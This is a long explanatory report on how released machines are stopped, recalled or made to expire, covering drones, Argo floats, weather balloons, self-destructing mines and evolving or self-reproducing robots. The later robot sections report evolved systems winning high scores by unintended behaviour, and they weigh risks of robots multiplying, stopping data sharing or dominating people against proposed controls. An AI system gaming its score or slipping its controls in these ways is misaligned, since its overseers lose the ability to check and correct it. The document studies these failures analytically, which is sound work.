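Stopping a drone in the air requires special legal authority in the United States, because laws against destroying aircraft, jamming radio signals and intercepting communications also apply to drones. Since 2018, Congress has allowed the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to track, take over or destroy drones that threaten certain people and places. The military and the Department of Energy have similar powers at their own sites. A December 2025 law extended interception powers to state and local police with approved training. Private companies and individuals still may not shoot drones down.

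Even an authorised officer has no good way to stop a drone over a crowd. Jamming the control link triggers the drone's lost-link routine, which may make it land in the crowd, and has no effect on a drone that follows a stored route without a link. Taking over the link gives more control, but works only with radio systems that the equipment recognises. Nets and projectiles work on almost any drone, but the wreck can fall on people. All these methods deal with one drone or a small group, so they suit a dangerous flight over a stadium much better than a defect spread across thousands of drones.

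Governments can also stop more machines from arriving. On 22 December 2025 the FCC, the US radio regulator, stopped granting new equipment authorisations for foreign-made drones. A new model generally needs this authorisation before anyone may import or sell it. The change did not affect drones that people already owned, and shops could keep selling models that were already approved.

A ban of this kind therefore takes years to change which drones are flying. Even if all sales had stopped that day, and drones lasted four years on average with a constant rate of retirement, 29 per cent of those in use would still be flying five years later (e^(−5/4) ≈ 0.29). Continued sales of older models slow the decline. DJI made more than 96 per cent of the drones in the sensor study, so the remaining stock will be large for some time.

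The ban may also make those drones harder to recall. A maker that can no longer introduce new models has less reason to keep American service centres open, stock spare parts or write updates for old models. Regulators can reduce this problem by exempting safety updates and replacement parts from import restrictions, and by letting makers sell their remaining approved models only if they support existing machines.

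## Machines that will not be collected

A recall works only if someone finds the machines, and for some machines nobody intends to look. The alternative is to design a machine to expire without help, which can mean four things:

- It stops acting, for example because its battery is flat.
- It can no longer act, because an essential part has worn out or destroyed itself.
- Someone removes it.
- It decays into materials that do little harm.

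A rule may secure one of these outcomes and not the others, as the table shows.

| Machine | Stops acting | Can no longer act | Removed | Decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lost in a field | When the battery is flat | No, it works again once charged | Only if someone finds it | Very slowly |
| Argo ocean float | After about five years | In practice yes, at depth | About one in ten | Slowly, on the seabed |
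| Weather-balloon instrument | Within hours or days | Usually, once the battery is flat | Rarely | Very slowly |
| Mine that blows itself up | At the set time | Yes | No, fragments remain | Very slowly |
| Mine with a dead battery | When the battery runs out | Yes, if the design works | No, the explosive remains | Very slowly |

### Floats that sink

Argo, an international research programme that began in 1999, has about 4,000 floats drifting in the world's oceans. Each is 1.6 to 2 metres tall and weighs 20 to 30 kilograms, according to *The Argo Program*, a page by Germany's maritime agency, BSH. To rise, a float pumps oil from an internal reservoir into an external bladder, which increases the float's volume but not its weight. It measures temperature and salinity on the way up and sends the results by satellite, then sinks again. The battery lasts about 200 of these cycles, or five years.

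Research teams deploy an average of 830 floats a year, according to *Analysis of the global shipping traffic*, a 2023 study of whether ships could recover them. Over a five-year battery life, that adds up to 4,150 floats, close to the number in operation. Battery life therefore limits the size of the active fleet without any timer or command.

A float whose battery has run out can no longer surface and drifts at depth, according to Euro-Argo, the programme's European branch. It eventually sinks to the seabed and breaks down there. If teams recover one float in ten, about 750 a year stay in the ocean, weighing 15 to 22 tonnes in total.

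Argo estimates that people put as much plastic into the ocean in one year as its floats would in 4.4 million years, and that the natural flow of lead in one year equals what the floats would add in 83 million years. Euro-Argo adds that the floats would take more than 176,000 years to use as much aluminium as goes into drink cans in one year. If about 8 million tonnes of plastic enter the ocean each year, a common estimate, Argo's plastic comparison implies that its floats add 1.8 tonnes a year, or about two kilograms per float.

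These figures show that the floats are a negligible part of ocean pollution, but the same comparison could justify almost any release. A programme a thousand times larger would still need 4,400 years to match one year of plastic pollution. Argo's stronger argument is that its floats are about 300 kilometres apart, so harmful concentrations are unlikely to build up at any one site. That argument would not apply to a company that lost hundreds of delivery drones in the same harbour.

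Argo accepts that a few floats may be worth retrieving, such as those near ships already at work, but rejects routine recovery because of the cost. Floats are about 300 kilometres apart, a distance that takes a ship 16 hours at 10 knots. If the ship costs $30,000 a day, it spends $20,000 to reach the next float, roughly the price of a basic new one, and burns tonnes of fuel to retrieve some 25 kilograms of equipment.

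Floats also drift across maritime borders. In 1999 the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UN body for ocean science, resolved that coastal states must be told in advance about any deployment of floats that might drift into their waters, including the exact location of the deployment. Under guidelines from 2008, a state can ask for notice before a float enters its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. It can also object to the publication of data that bear directly on its natural resources. These rules do not require anyone to retrieve the float.

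Leaving machines in place also means nobody can repair them. In early 2021 the leading maker of Argo's measuring instruments announced that a manufacturing change at the end of 2018 had caused more of its salinity sensors to drift. Argo would have deployed about 1,700 floats between those dates, though only some had the faulty sensors. Scientists can flag or correct the bad readings, but the sensors will stay in the water until the floats stop working. That is tolerable because a faulty float produces poor data and seldom endangers anyone. A defect that made floats rise under ships would be much harder to accept.

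### Balloons that rely on low weight

American rules for unmanned free balloons rely mainly on low weight to make them harmless. Under eCFR's *Part 101—Moored Balloons, Kites, Amateur Rockets, and Unmanned Free Balloons*, in its July 2026 version, a balloon is exempt from most requirements unless it has at least one of these features:

- a package heavier than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) that also weighs more than three ounces per square inch of its smallest face
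- any single package heavier than six pounds
- two or more packages that together weigh more than 12 pounds
- a rope or other suspension that takes a force of more than 50 pounds to separate the payload from the balloon.

The 50-pound figure concerns only how easily the payload breaks away, not how hard a balloon may hit an aircraft. The rule has no limit on impact energy, unlike the FAA's standards for drones that fly over people.

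The operator of an exempt balloon must not create a hazard to people or property, but does not need a device to end the flight. A heavier balloon must have two independent ways to release its payload and two ways to bring down the balloon. Its operator must notify air traffic control before launch and record the balloon's position at least every two hours.

Exempt balloons make up nearly all the traffic. An advisory committee estimated in the FAA's *Part 101 Modernization Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) that the United States has 77,200 exempt flights a year and only 810 by heavier balloons. About 73,000 of the exempt flights carry radiosondes, weather instruments that typically weigh less than 3.5 ounces (100 grams). The balloon climbs to about 100,000 feet and bursts, and the instrument comes down under a parachute. The flight takes two to three hours, and the operators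 do not try to recover the instruments.

The committee considered requiring transponders, which would make the balloons visible to controllers and airliners, but rejected the requirement for the light class. A suitable system weighs five to eight pounds and costs $4,500 to $7,000, while a typical radiosonde flight costs less than $450. Adding a transponder would also bring the weight of an instrument lighter than an apple to at least five pounds, so a collision would do far more damage. The committee thought the National Weather Service would probably have to recover its 73,000 instruments a year as well, because current environmental assessments allow it to leave only the present, lighter ones uncollected.

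The committee reviewed safety reports from 2012 to 2024 to judge the existing danger. It counted 19 reported strikes, two of them with some damage, though pilots often could not tell whether they had hit a balloon or a drone. It could not definitely attribute any damage to a free balloon. If the number of balloon flights stayed constant over that period, there was about one reported strike for every 53,000 flights. That record supports the exemption for radiosondes, but it is much weaker evidence about newer balloons that stay up for days.

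### The collision over Utah

On 16 October 2025, while the committee was completing its report, a United Airlines Boeing 737 hit an object at 36,000 feet near Moab, Utah. The impact broke the first officer's windshield and sprayed both pilots with glass. The captain had cuts on his arm, but nobody else among the 112 people on board was hurt. Cabin pressure held, and the crew diverted to Salt Lake City.

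Data in the NTSB's preliminary report strongly suggest that the object was a balloon from WindBorne Systems, a weather-data company, though the report does not formally identify it or determine a cause. The balloon had left Spokane, Washington, the previous morning. It sent its last message at 06:36, from 35,936 feet and about 16 kilometres south-west of the estimated collision point. A 73-knot wind from the south-west would have carried it to that point in about seven minutes, and the collision happened at 06:43.

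WindBorne said in its first statement, *UA 1093*, that it had designed the system to be safe in a mid-air collision and that the balloon weighed 2.4 pounds (1.1 kilograms) at launch. The balloon was well under the FAA's weight limits and lighter than the four-pound bird that an airliner's windshield must withstand without penetration.

Weight alone does not determine the force of a collision, however. The aircraft was travelling at 395 knots over the ground, almost directly against the balloon's track, so the two were closing at about 468 knots (241 metres per second). At its launch weight, the balloon would have had an energy relative to the aircraft of

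½ × 1.09 × 241² ≈ 31,600 joules.

A 2.4-pound object has the same kinetic energy as a four-pound bird if it hits only 29 per cent faster. A compact bag of ballast can also concentrate the force more than a bird's body, which spreads on impact. WindBorne used fine silica sand and no large metal parts, but it has since concluded that spreading the ballast over a larger area could further reduce the concentration of force.

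Time at altitude also mattered. A radiosonde balloon climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute spends roughly ten minutes between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, where airliners cruise. The WindBorne balloon had spent the whole hour before the collision between 35,800 and 36,200 feet, as much exposure as six such climbs. Part 101 treats the two alike because it limits the weight and construction of light balloons but not their time in the air. The proposed Part 108 permits have a similar gap because they do not limit flying hours.

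WindBorne's official notice to pilots about the launch expired at 17:00 on 15 October, nearly 14 hours before the collision, so the committee's proposal to require launch notices for all light balloons probably would not have prevented it. A second proposal, to give controllers live tracking data from balloon operators, would help more, because WindBorne knew the balloon's position until a few minutes before the impact. The committee, which included a WindBorne representative, met again after the collision but kept its recommendations unchanged until the NTSB finished its analysis. Neither proposal appears in the July 2026 rules.

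WindBorne later called the damage "unacceptable", as quoted in KTVU's *Silicon Valley startup says its balloon may have cracked windshield*. WindBorne's *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025) describes software, in use since 20 October 2025, that keeps its balloons away from 30,000 to 40,000 feet as much as possible. The post gives no figures for how much time the balloons now spend at those heights. The company was also adding aircraft positions so that its computers could calculate new flight plans and send them to the balloons by satellite. The satellite link limits how late a balloon can react. The preliminary report places the loss of contact within just over seven minutes, which suggests that the balloon reported about every seven minutes. At the closing speed over Utah, an aircraft and a balloon starting 100 kilometres apart would meet in less time than that.

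The company also redesigned the ballast as a long, thin "string bean" that hangs vertically, so that an aircraft hitting it from the side would meet less weight at any one point. This shape would do badly on Part 101's density test for packages over four pounds, which divides the weight by the area of the *smallest* face and sets a limit of three ounces per square inch. If 2.4 pounds (38.4 ounces) of ballast fills a cube with four-inch sides, each face is 16 square inches and the result is 2.4, within the limit. The same ballast in a strip one inch square and 64 inches long has an end face of one square inch, so the result is 38.4, although the figure for its long side is only 0.6. If the FAA extended the present test to lighter payloads, it would penalise a design that may be safer. A better test would be to fire the ballast at a real windshield at cruising speed.

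### Mines that destroy or disable themselves

The clearest numerical rule on expiry comes from the law of war. *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, covers mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire by artillery, rocket or mortar. Nobody places these mines by hand, so their positions are uncertain and the army may never return to collect them.

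Such mines must have two mechanisms, as UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, explains. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as the battery, runs out for good. For anti-personnel mines, the protocol's technical annex sets two limits:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
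- With both mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. To get from 1,000 to 10, self-deactivation must succeed in at least 99 per cent of the mines that failed to destroy themselves (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). A defect that disables both self-destruction and self-deactivation can easily break this limit. If one mine in 500 has such a defect, 20 of the 10,000 will still work, however reliable the others are. A battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the timer never starts.

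The limits leave two gaps. The protocol does not set how quickly the 1,000 remaining mines must become inactive between day 30 and day 120, so all of them could stay dangerous for most of that time. After day 120, up to 990 dead mines may still lie among the 10 live ones. Farmers and clearance teams cannot tell which mines are live, so they have to treat them all as live.

The limit of one in 1,000 is also much harder to verify than the limit of 10 per cent. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves on time, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days, the tester must check about 3,000 mines and find none still working.

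Field evidence from before the protocol comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. According to a 2002 GAO report, the Defense Department's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 implied about 12 unexploded mines, but a clearance contractor found nearly 2,000 in one sector of the battlefield in Kuwait. Those made up 1.7 per cent of all the mines scattered, more than 150 times the claimed rate but well within the 10 per cent that the protocol later allowed. The total may have been higher because other sectors also had mines. Some of the 2,000 may never have activated, and a count of unexploded mines does not show how many could still explode. The count is therefore strong evidence against the claimed rate, but it leaves open whether the mines would have met the 120-day limit.

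Governments have not agreed to apply the same numerical requirements to every mine. The protocol requires expiry mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only as far as feasible. When countries discussed stricter rules for these mines in 2006, "active life" was among the most controversial issues, according to a document published by UNODA. Most countries have joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The main reason for including them is that they still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child during the weeks when they are active.

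### Permission that runs out

A drone maker could apply the same idea without explosives. The drone would store a permission to fly, valid for, say, 30 days, and the maker's server would renew it whenever the drone connected to the internet. A drone that stayed offline for longer would not take off. The drone should check the permission only before takeoff, so that an expiry doesn't interrupt a flight.

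A maker could ground defective drones that a compulsory update cannot reach, such as the 1,160 left over in the earlier recall example, by no longer renewing their permission to take off. After a month, none of them could take off unless their owners had altered the software. A regulator could also set limits like those for mines, such as requiring that no more than one drone in 1,000 can take off 120 days after its last contact.

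The drawback is that every drone then depends on the maker's server and on its own clock. If the maker goes bankrupt, working drones become scrap. A timing error could stop a whole model at once, as apparently happened to GoPro's Karma. A farmer far from a mobile network could lose the use of a working machine. An independent body could hold a copy of the renewal system in case the company closes, and owners could renew by hand with a code. The arrangement makes most sense for large commercial fleets, whose machines connect every day anyway.

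Letting a drone's permission expire achieves only the first of the four outcomes. The drone stops flying, but someone could reactivate it, and its battery and frame stay where they are.

### Materials that decay

Engineers have made several biodegradable robot parts. These are difficult to design because they must stay intact while the machine works and then decay soon afterwards. In 2020, Melanie Baumgartner and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz reported an elastic gelatin gel for soft robots that was durable in use but broke down fully after disposal. In 2023, Ellen Rumley, David Preninger and colleagues described artificial muscles made from biodegradable plastic film, oil and a salty gelatin gel. The muscles lasted for more than 100,000 movements and performed about as well as ordinary ones.

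Those muscles work by electrostatic attraction and need a high voltage, which conventional electronics supplied. A robot with biodegradable muscles would therefore leave behind its power supply, wiring and control chip. Those parts are the most likely to contain toxic metals, so a machine that is 90 per cent biodegradable by weight could still cause most of the chemical harm that a conventional one could.

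Simple sensors have come closer to decaying completely. Takaaki Kasuga and colleagues at Osaka University built a soil-moisture sensor from wood-based paper, natural wax, carbon and tin. It needs no battery because it receives power wirelessly. They reported in 2023 that more than 95 per cent of its volume had degraded after 40 days in soil.

Measuring decay by volume can understate how much weight remains, because metals are dense. If the last 5 per cent of the volume were all tin, it would make up about a fifth of the sensor's original weight. The result also applies to only one kind of soil, and cold or dry ground would slow the microbes. A regulator that required decay would have to specify the place and temperature as well as the time, and test the whole device instead of adding up results for its materials.

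Materials that decay are poorly suited to Argo floats, which have to stay watertight for five years while repeatedly diving to about 2,000 metres, where the pressure is some 200 times that at the surface. A shell that softened in seawater would probably flood long before the five years were up. Smaller changes, such as using less plastic or a less toxic battery, are more realistic than a float that decays completely.

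Smaller devices do not necessarily expire either. In 2022 Vikram Iyer and colleagues at the University of Washington described wireless sensors that weigh about 30 milligrams and drift on the wind like dandelion seeds, up to 100 metres in a moderate breeze. They run on solar cells instead of a battery. Leaving out the battery removes a source of toxic waste, but a drained battery is also what ends an Argo float's working life. The sensors stop transmitting when it gets dark and can start again the next morning. Their chips and solar cells do not biodegrade. A release of 10,000 would weigh only about 300 grams, but each sensor is smaller than a fingernail and would have to be found individually.

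## Robots that evolve or reproduce

When an operator stops releasing drones, floats or balloons, the number in use can only fall, whereas robots that built copies of themselves could keep increasing. If each copy also differed slightly from its parent, tests on the first robots would become less and less reliable for predicting how later ones behave.

Researchers have built robots that copy themselves and, separately, robots with evolved controllers or bodies. People supplied parts, power or decisions in all the experiments described here, so the risk depends on which steps the researchers automated.

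### The evolutionary cycle

An evolving system repeats five steps:

1. **Description.** A code, called the genotype, specifies a robot's body, its controller or both.
2. **Variation.** The system changes a description at random (mutation) or mixes two of them (recombination).
3. **Construction.** A person or machine turns the new description into a robot. For a controller, this only means loading software.
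4. **Trial.** The robot attempts a task and receives a score, called its fitness.
5. **Selection.** Descriptions with higher scores are more likely to become the parents of the next generation.

When robots evolve, the engineer designs the code, the rules of variation and the score rather than the robot itself, and the evolutionary process produces the robot's design. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) calls this second-order engineering. It makes safety review harder, because approval of one robot does not cover its descendants. The reviewer also has to examine the score, the range of designs the code allows and the tests each new robot must pass.

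Four kinds of research often go under the same name, and they carry different risks.

| Method | What changes | Where the trials take place | Can it add robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving controllers in simulation | Software, before release | On a computer | No |
| Embodied evolution | Software, during use | On working robots | No |
| Evolving bodies | The body and usually the software | On a computer, in hardware or both | Only if someone or something builds the new designs |
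| Copying without variation | Nothing | No trials | Yes, while parts last |

### Controllers evolved in simulation

Suppose researchers try 100 controllers in each of 100 generations and give every controller ten three-minute trials. On real robots this would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months without a break. Most researchers therefore run the trials on a computer and copy only the best controllers to real robots.

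Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, did this for up to ten small boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about €300. They evolved controllers for four tasks: travelling together to a point, spreading out, gathering, and monitoring an area. For the travel task, the score was

*score = average progress × S*

Progress is the share of its starting distance that a boat has covered, averaged over all the boats and the whole trial. *S* is a safety factor:

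*S = 0.1 + 0.9 × m/3*

Here *m* is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial, and any distance above three counts as three. A controller that makes 80 per cent progress and keeps the boats at least three metres apart scores 0.8. One that makes 90 per cent progress but lets two boats come as close as one metre scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A controller whose boats collide still keeps a tenth of its progress score, so the formula discourages collisions but does not rule them out.

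The researchers tested the best controllers in Lisbon, in a basin of 300 by 190 metres connected to the river Tagus. Eight boats travelled to a series of points without colliding, performing about as well as in simulation. They kept working as a group even though they drifted twice as fast as the simulation had assumed and their motors sometimes stopped. In the monitoring task, some boats briefly left the area because of wind, currents, GPS errors or crowding. The boundary was only one of the controller's inputs, so it was a weaker barrier than a geofence that stops the boat.

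The trial is good evidence that evolved controllers can work outdoors, at least for a small group in sheltered water. People built the boats and the simulator, wrote the scoring rules, chose the controllers, and set the order and length of the tasks in the final mission. Duarte and his co-authors add that boats in real use would have to deal safely with other vessels, which may need some hand-written software. Evolution had finished before the boats entered the water, so a regulator could have tested the exact controllers they would use.

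### Controllers that evolve during use

In embodied evolution, robots evolve their controllers while they work. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Each robot runs a controller for a while and measures its own performance. When two robots meet, they exchange descriptions of their controllers. Later, each robot, rather than a central computer, picks parents from the descriptions it has collected, varies them and switches to the resulting controller.

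Ficici, Watson and Pollack, who named the method in 1999, were among the first to try it on real robots. Their eight small robots learned to approach a light, and the evolved controllers did better than one the researchers had written by hand. People built the robots, chose the task and supplied electricity through the floor. Later researchers have used real robots for other simple tasks and have simulated groups of 100 or more. Bredeche and his co-authors think the tasks tried to date are too simple to be of much practical interest.

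The method helps when nobody can model the surroundings in advance, but it can only test a new controller by running it on a robot. If 100 robots each try a new controller every hour, and 1 per cent of the new controllers are dangerous, there will be 24 dangerous trials a day. These may only dent some robots in a laboratory, but on a pavement they would involve pedestrians.

The robots may also evolve to do something other than their task. Bredeche and colleagues warn that evolution can favour behaviour that makes robots meet more often, because a description spreads only if its robot meets others. Robots meant to spread out over a bay might gradually gather in one corner because their descriptions get copied there.

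### Evolved bodies

A robot's new software takes seconds to load, but a new body has to be manufactured. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation, then 3D-printed the plastic parts. According to the *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017), they produced three machines and snapped standard motors into them after printing.

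*Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) reviews later attempts to run more of the evolutionary cycle in hardware. One group evolved swimming robots to study how backbones developed, but building each generation by hand took days to weeks. In a 2015 experiment, a robotic arm stacked and glued a handful of cubes into simple moving robots. The arm needed help with construction in some trials, and an external computer controlled the finished robots. Eiben concluded that a full system of robots reproducing and evolving in the real world had "never been realized".

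The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by British and Dutch universities, tried to automate the construction of robots. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Software evolved a body plan in simulation, and a 3D printer made a plastic skeleton. A robotic arm then inserted a unit containing the processor and battery, clipped on wheels, joints or sensors, and connected the cables. The finished robot received its controller by radio. People supplied the plastic, the prefabricated components, the printer and the arm, so the robots did not reproduce on their own.

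The hardware also limited evolution more than the researchers had expected. Many designs that worked in simulation could not be printed or assembled, or would have overloaded the power supply. The team filtered out or repaired these designs, but that made the remaining robots less varied and gave evolution fewer ways to improve them. The permitted variations were also poorly suited to the robots' surroundings. As a result, the system became much less able to produce useful adaptations. Angus and colleagues present the project as a source of lessons rather than as a successful design.

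### Robots that copy or rebuild themselves

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a simpler approach, in which the robot handles only finished modules. According to Cornell's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), each module was a cube about four inches (10 centimetres) wide with a motor, electromagnets and the complete copying program. A stack of four cubes bent over and put its top cube on the table. It then collected more cubes from "feeding stations" and added them to the new stack, which helped by standing itself up.

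Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* describes robots that took two and a half minutes to make one copy. People refilled the feeding stations, and the table supplied the power. The robots had no function besides copying themselves, and they did not evolve because each copy was identical to its parent.

In a follow-up, *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), the group used evolution to design robots that could copy themselves on a flat surface. A program searched first for a suitable shape and then for the sequence of movements, and it found three robots that could make complete copies. Although evolution produced the designs, the robots did not pass on new variations of their own. The group's physical robots reached two generations.

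Lipson, who led the Cornell laboratory, treats self-copying as a matter of degree that depends on the environment. He and a colleague pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, badly in a desert and hardly at all in deep space. By the same reasoning, the Cornell robot replicates well on its powered table but not at all elsewhere.

Lipson's later group at Columbia University worked on robots that grow and repair themselves by taking in modules, including from other robots. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots built from magnetic bars that lengthen and shorten. Each 280-gram bar extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars joined into flat shapes, which combined and folded into a tetrahedron (a triangular pyramid). The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about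 two thirds faster down a slope. In another test, a robot dropped a bar with a flat battery and replaced it with one it found.

The robots' "metabolism" can use only modules of their own kind, and a person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment. The team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course and learning to steer the folding step, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. The experiments showed growth and repair but not evolution, because no description was varied or selected.

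The researchers also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The bars formed the flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron in 44.3 per cent of runs, but never formed the tetrahedron itself. Wyder and colleagues infer from their success by remote control that more random runs would eventually have produced one. That is plausible, but we still know little about how long it would take. With no success in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below about 0.15 per cent.

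Completed robots can make the step easier. In another experiment, a finished robot stood on a raised platform, reached through a slot and lifted the bars below so that they could close into a new tetrahedron. After changes and practice over 61 trials, the final set-up produced three tetrahedrons in ten attempts. This was the closest the project came to reproduction, though people still supplied the bars and the platform and did the steering.

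### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Artificial evolution improves whatever its scoring test measures, and the result may differ from what the designers wanted. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s and rewarded them for moving fast. Some evolved to be tall and fall over, which gave them a high speed without walking. This happened only in simulation, and Sims could correct it by changing the test.

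Duarte and colleagues warn that evolution tends to produce controllers that rely on features found only in the simulator, and this happened mildly with their own boats. In the spreading task, boats scored well for staying 20 metres from their nearest neighbour. In simulation, the evolved boats held their positions by turning in small, slow circles, with an average error of about one metre. The real boats made wider circles and drifted out of place. The best controller had an error of two metres on the water, and two others did considerably worse, although all three had looked equally good in simulation.

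Hardware trials do not remove the problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported evolving a physical electronic circuit to produce a regular oscillation. One circuit got a high score by acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers, which the researchers had not meant to include in the experiment.

A trick that relies on a simulator's mistakes usually fails on a real machine, but the evolved radio passed its physical tests and would have failed only after someone moved the computers. A regulator should ask for trials in several places and with different equipment nearby, because good performance in one test hall may depend on something in that hall.

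### How fast a population could grow

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of working copies one machine makes in its lifetime. It equals the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a Columbia robot succeeded in three of ten attempts without human help, three attempts would give an *R* of 0.9 and four would give 1.2. Each new tetrahedron would also have to find a seventh bar before it could help others in the same way.

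Starting with *N* machines, the size of generation *n* is

*N × R^n*

The next table starts with 100 machines, counted as generation 0, and assumes that *R* stays the same.

| *R* | Generation 10 | Generation 50 | Total up to generation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | Fewer than 1 | About 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 1.1 | 259 | About 11,700 | About 128,000 |

When *R* is below 1, the total has a limit of *N* ÷ (1 − *R*). If the process starts with 100 machines and *R* is 0.9, the limit is 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 machines, including the first 100. When *R* is 1.1, the population doubles about every seven generations. Reaching generation 50 would take about two hours at two and a half minutes per generation, as at Cornell, or 50 years at one year per generation.

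Averages are less useful when only one machine escapes. Suppose each machine makes a random number of copies, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. A single machine's line would still die out with a probability of about 82 per cent, because the first few machines may happen to make no copies. If 100 machines escaped and their lines were independent, the chance that all 100 would die out is less than one in a hundred million. Containment therefore matters even when most single escapes would die out.

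Several things would slow real growth:

- **Parts:** At seven bars per robot and over $200 of materials per bar, the 128,000 robots in the last row would need about 900,000 bars, costing about $180 million. Taking bars from other robots would not increase the number of bars.
- **Power:** Every new robot needs electricity, and a crowded charging point leaves each one less time to build.
- **Wear and errors:** If copies inherit weak magnets or faulty software, the chance of success falls from one generation to the next.
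- **People:** Owners and officials can collect robots, stop deliveries or close the site.

A fixed supply of parts per generation would turn exponential growth into constant output. Suppose someone delivers 1,400 bars per generation, enough for 200 robots, and the robots do not reuse old bars. A population growing from 100 at *R* = 1.1 would reach that limit in the eighth generation, and no later generation could exceed 200 robots.

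In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues described clusters of living frog cells that swept loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new moving clusters. These clusters also depended on people, because the researchers had to supply the loose cells. Reproduction lasted four generations at most, even with a shape that a computer had chosen for the purpose.

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

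Eiben and colleagues, who come from computer science, ecology and philosophy, identify three risks from evolving robots.

Multiplication is the risk that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or materials, even though a single robot could be harmless. This requires an *R* above 1 in the open environment, which none of these experiments has come close to showing.

Maladaptation means that robots become better at their task in ways that harm people. For example, robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. Selection depends only on the score, so a harmful method spreads if it scores well. This risk has the best evidence, because Sims's creatures and the evolved radio show the same mechanism on a small scale. It can arise even if robots don't physically reproduce, because embodied evolution can spread a harmful controller among existing robots.

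Domination means that robots become intellectually, physically or emotionally superior to people and begin to arrange human life, perhaps kindly, as a parent does for a child. No robot-evolution experiment has produced evidence for this. A ban on robot evolution would not prevent domination, because people could also hand over decisions to capable, conventionally designed machines.

### Testing the proposed controls

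The first proposed control is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. The operator could count them, limit daily output, test every new robot and use a stop switch to end production. *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, by Nitschke and Eiben, goes further and recommends rejecting designs in which robots reproduce on their own, as animals do.

Shutting down the facility that makes the robots is the strongest of the proposals because it directly reduces the reproduction number, *R*, to zero. But robots already released keep working. If the facility makes 20 a day and each lasts 500 days, there will be 10,000 in use when it closes, and the last will wear out 500 days later. The operator therefore needs a separate way to stop or collect them.

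A central facility also does not control embodied evolution, because robots pass controllers to one another by radio. Controlling it would require each robot to reject any new controller that the facility had not digitally signed. The facility could then test controllers before signing them, but this would slow adaptation and remove much of the benefit of evolving during use. The case for evolving robots is also strongest where they are hard to control, such as on the seabed or another planet, where people cannot supervise them closely and a stop command may arrive late or not at all.

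The second control is prediction software that would simulate future generations and warn people of dangerous changes. Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that such a complex system cannot yet be predicted accurately, but note that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. The comparison works better for population size than for new behaviour. A forecaster can estimate the number of robots from births and losses, but cannot easily assign a probability to a behaviour that nobody has imagined.

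Even the population is hard to forecast when *R* is close to 1. Starting with 100 robots, an *R* of 0.95 leaves about 8 in generation 50, while 1.05 gives about 1,150. An error of a few per cent in estimating *R* would therefore make it impossible to tell whether the population will grow or die out. It would be safer to count the robots regularly and halt production at a fixed number.

The third control is to build values into the robots, such as having no drive to reproduce outside the facility. But mutation can remove such a value. Suppose this happens in one copy in 1,000, and that losing the value neither helps nor hinders reproduction. After 50 generations, about 5 per cent of the robots would lack it, or about 570 in the population of 11,700.

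Eiben and his co-authors therefore want the facility to check that each new robot still has the required values. If the check catches 99 per cent of robots that lack a required value, and its misses are random, the expected number of such robots in generation 50 falls to about 0.1, because the facility also checks the descendants of any robot it missed. If those descendants inherit whatever let the first robot pass, the expected number is about six. Using several different checks would help more than repeating the same one.

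Engineers could also put a safety rule in a part of the robot that evolution cannot alter, such as a speed limit in the motor's electronics. This works for quantities a robot can measure, but building a circuit that enforces "do not harm human interests" is much harder.

A fourth measure is to make every robot depend on a part that people control. This would be easy to start because current robots already depend on factory-made chips, motors and batteries. The supply of the part would then cap the number of robots, as long as robots cannot make, replace or reuse it.

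Reuse matters because robots can take modules from other robots, as the Columbia robots can. If people supply 1,000 essential parts and robots recover 80 per cent of them from machines that wear out, the parts will eventually make 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5,000 robots, though never more than 1,000 at once. A part that wears out with the robot would prevent this reuse. Ordinary products should also neither contain the part nor be able to use it. If the robots needed common phone batteries, evolution might favour those that took them from phones.

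Data recorders are the fifth control. Eiben and his co-authors think robots that stop sharing operating data are a more realistic danger than robots that build a secret factory. They suggest requiring robots to carry a recorder like an aircraft's. Investigators could use it to explain an accident, and a family tree of all the robots could help them find others with the same fault.

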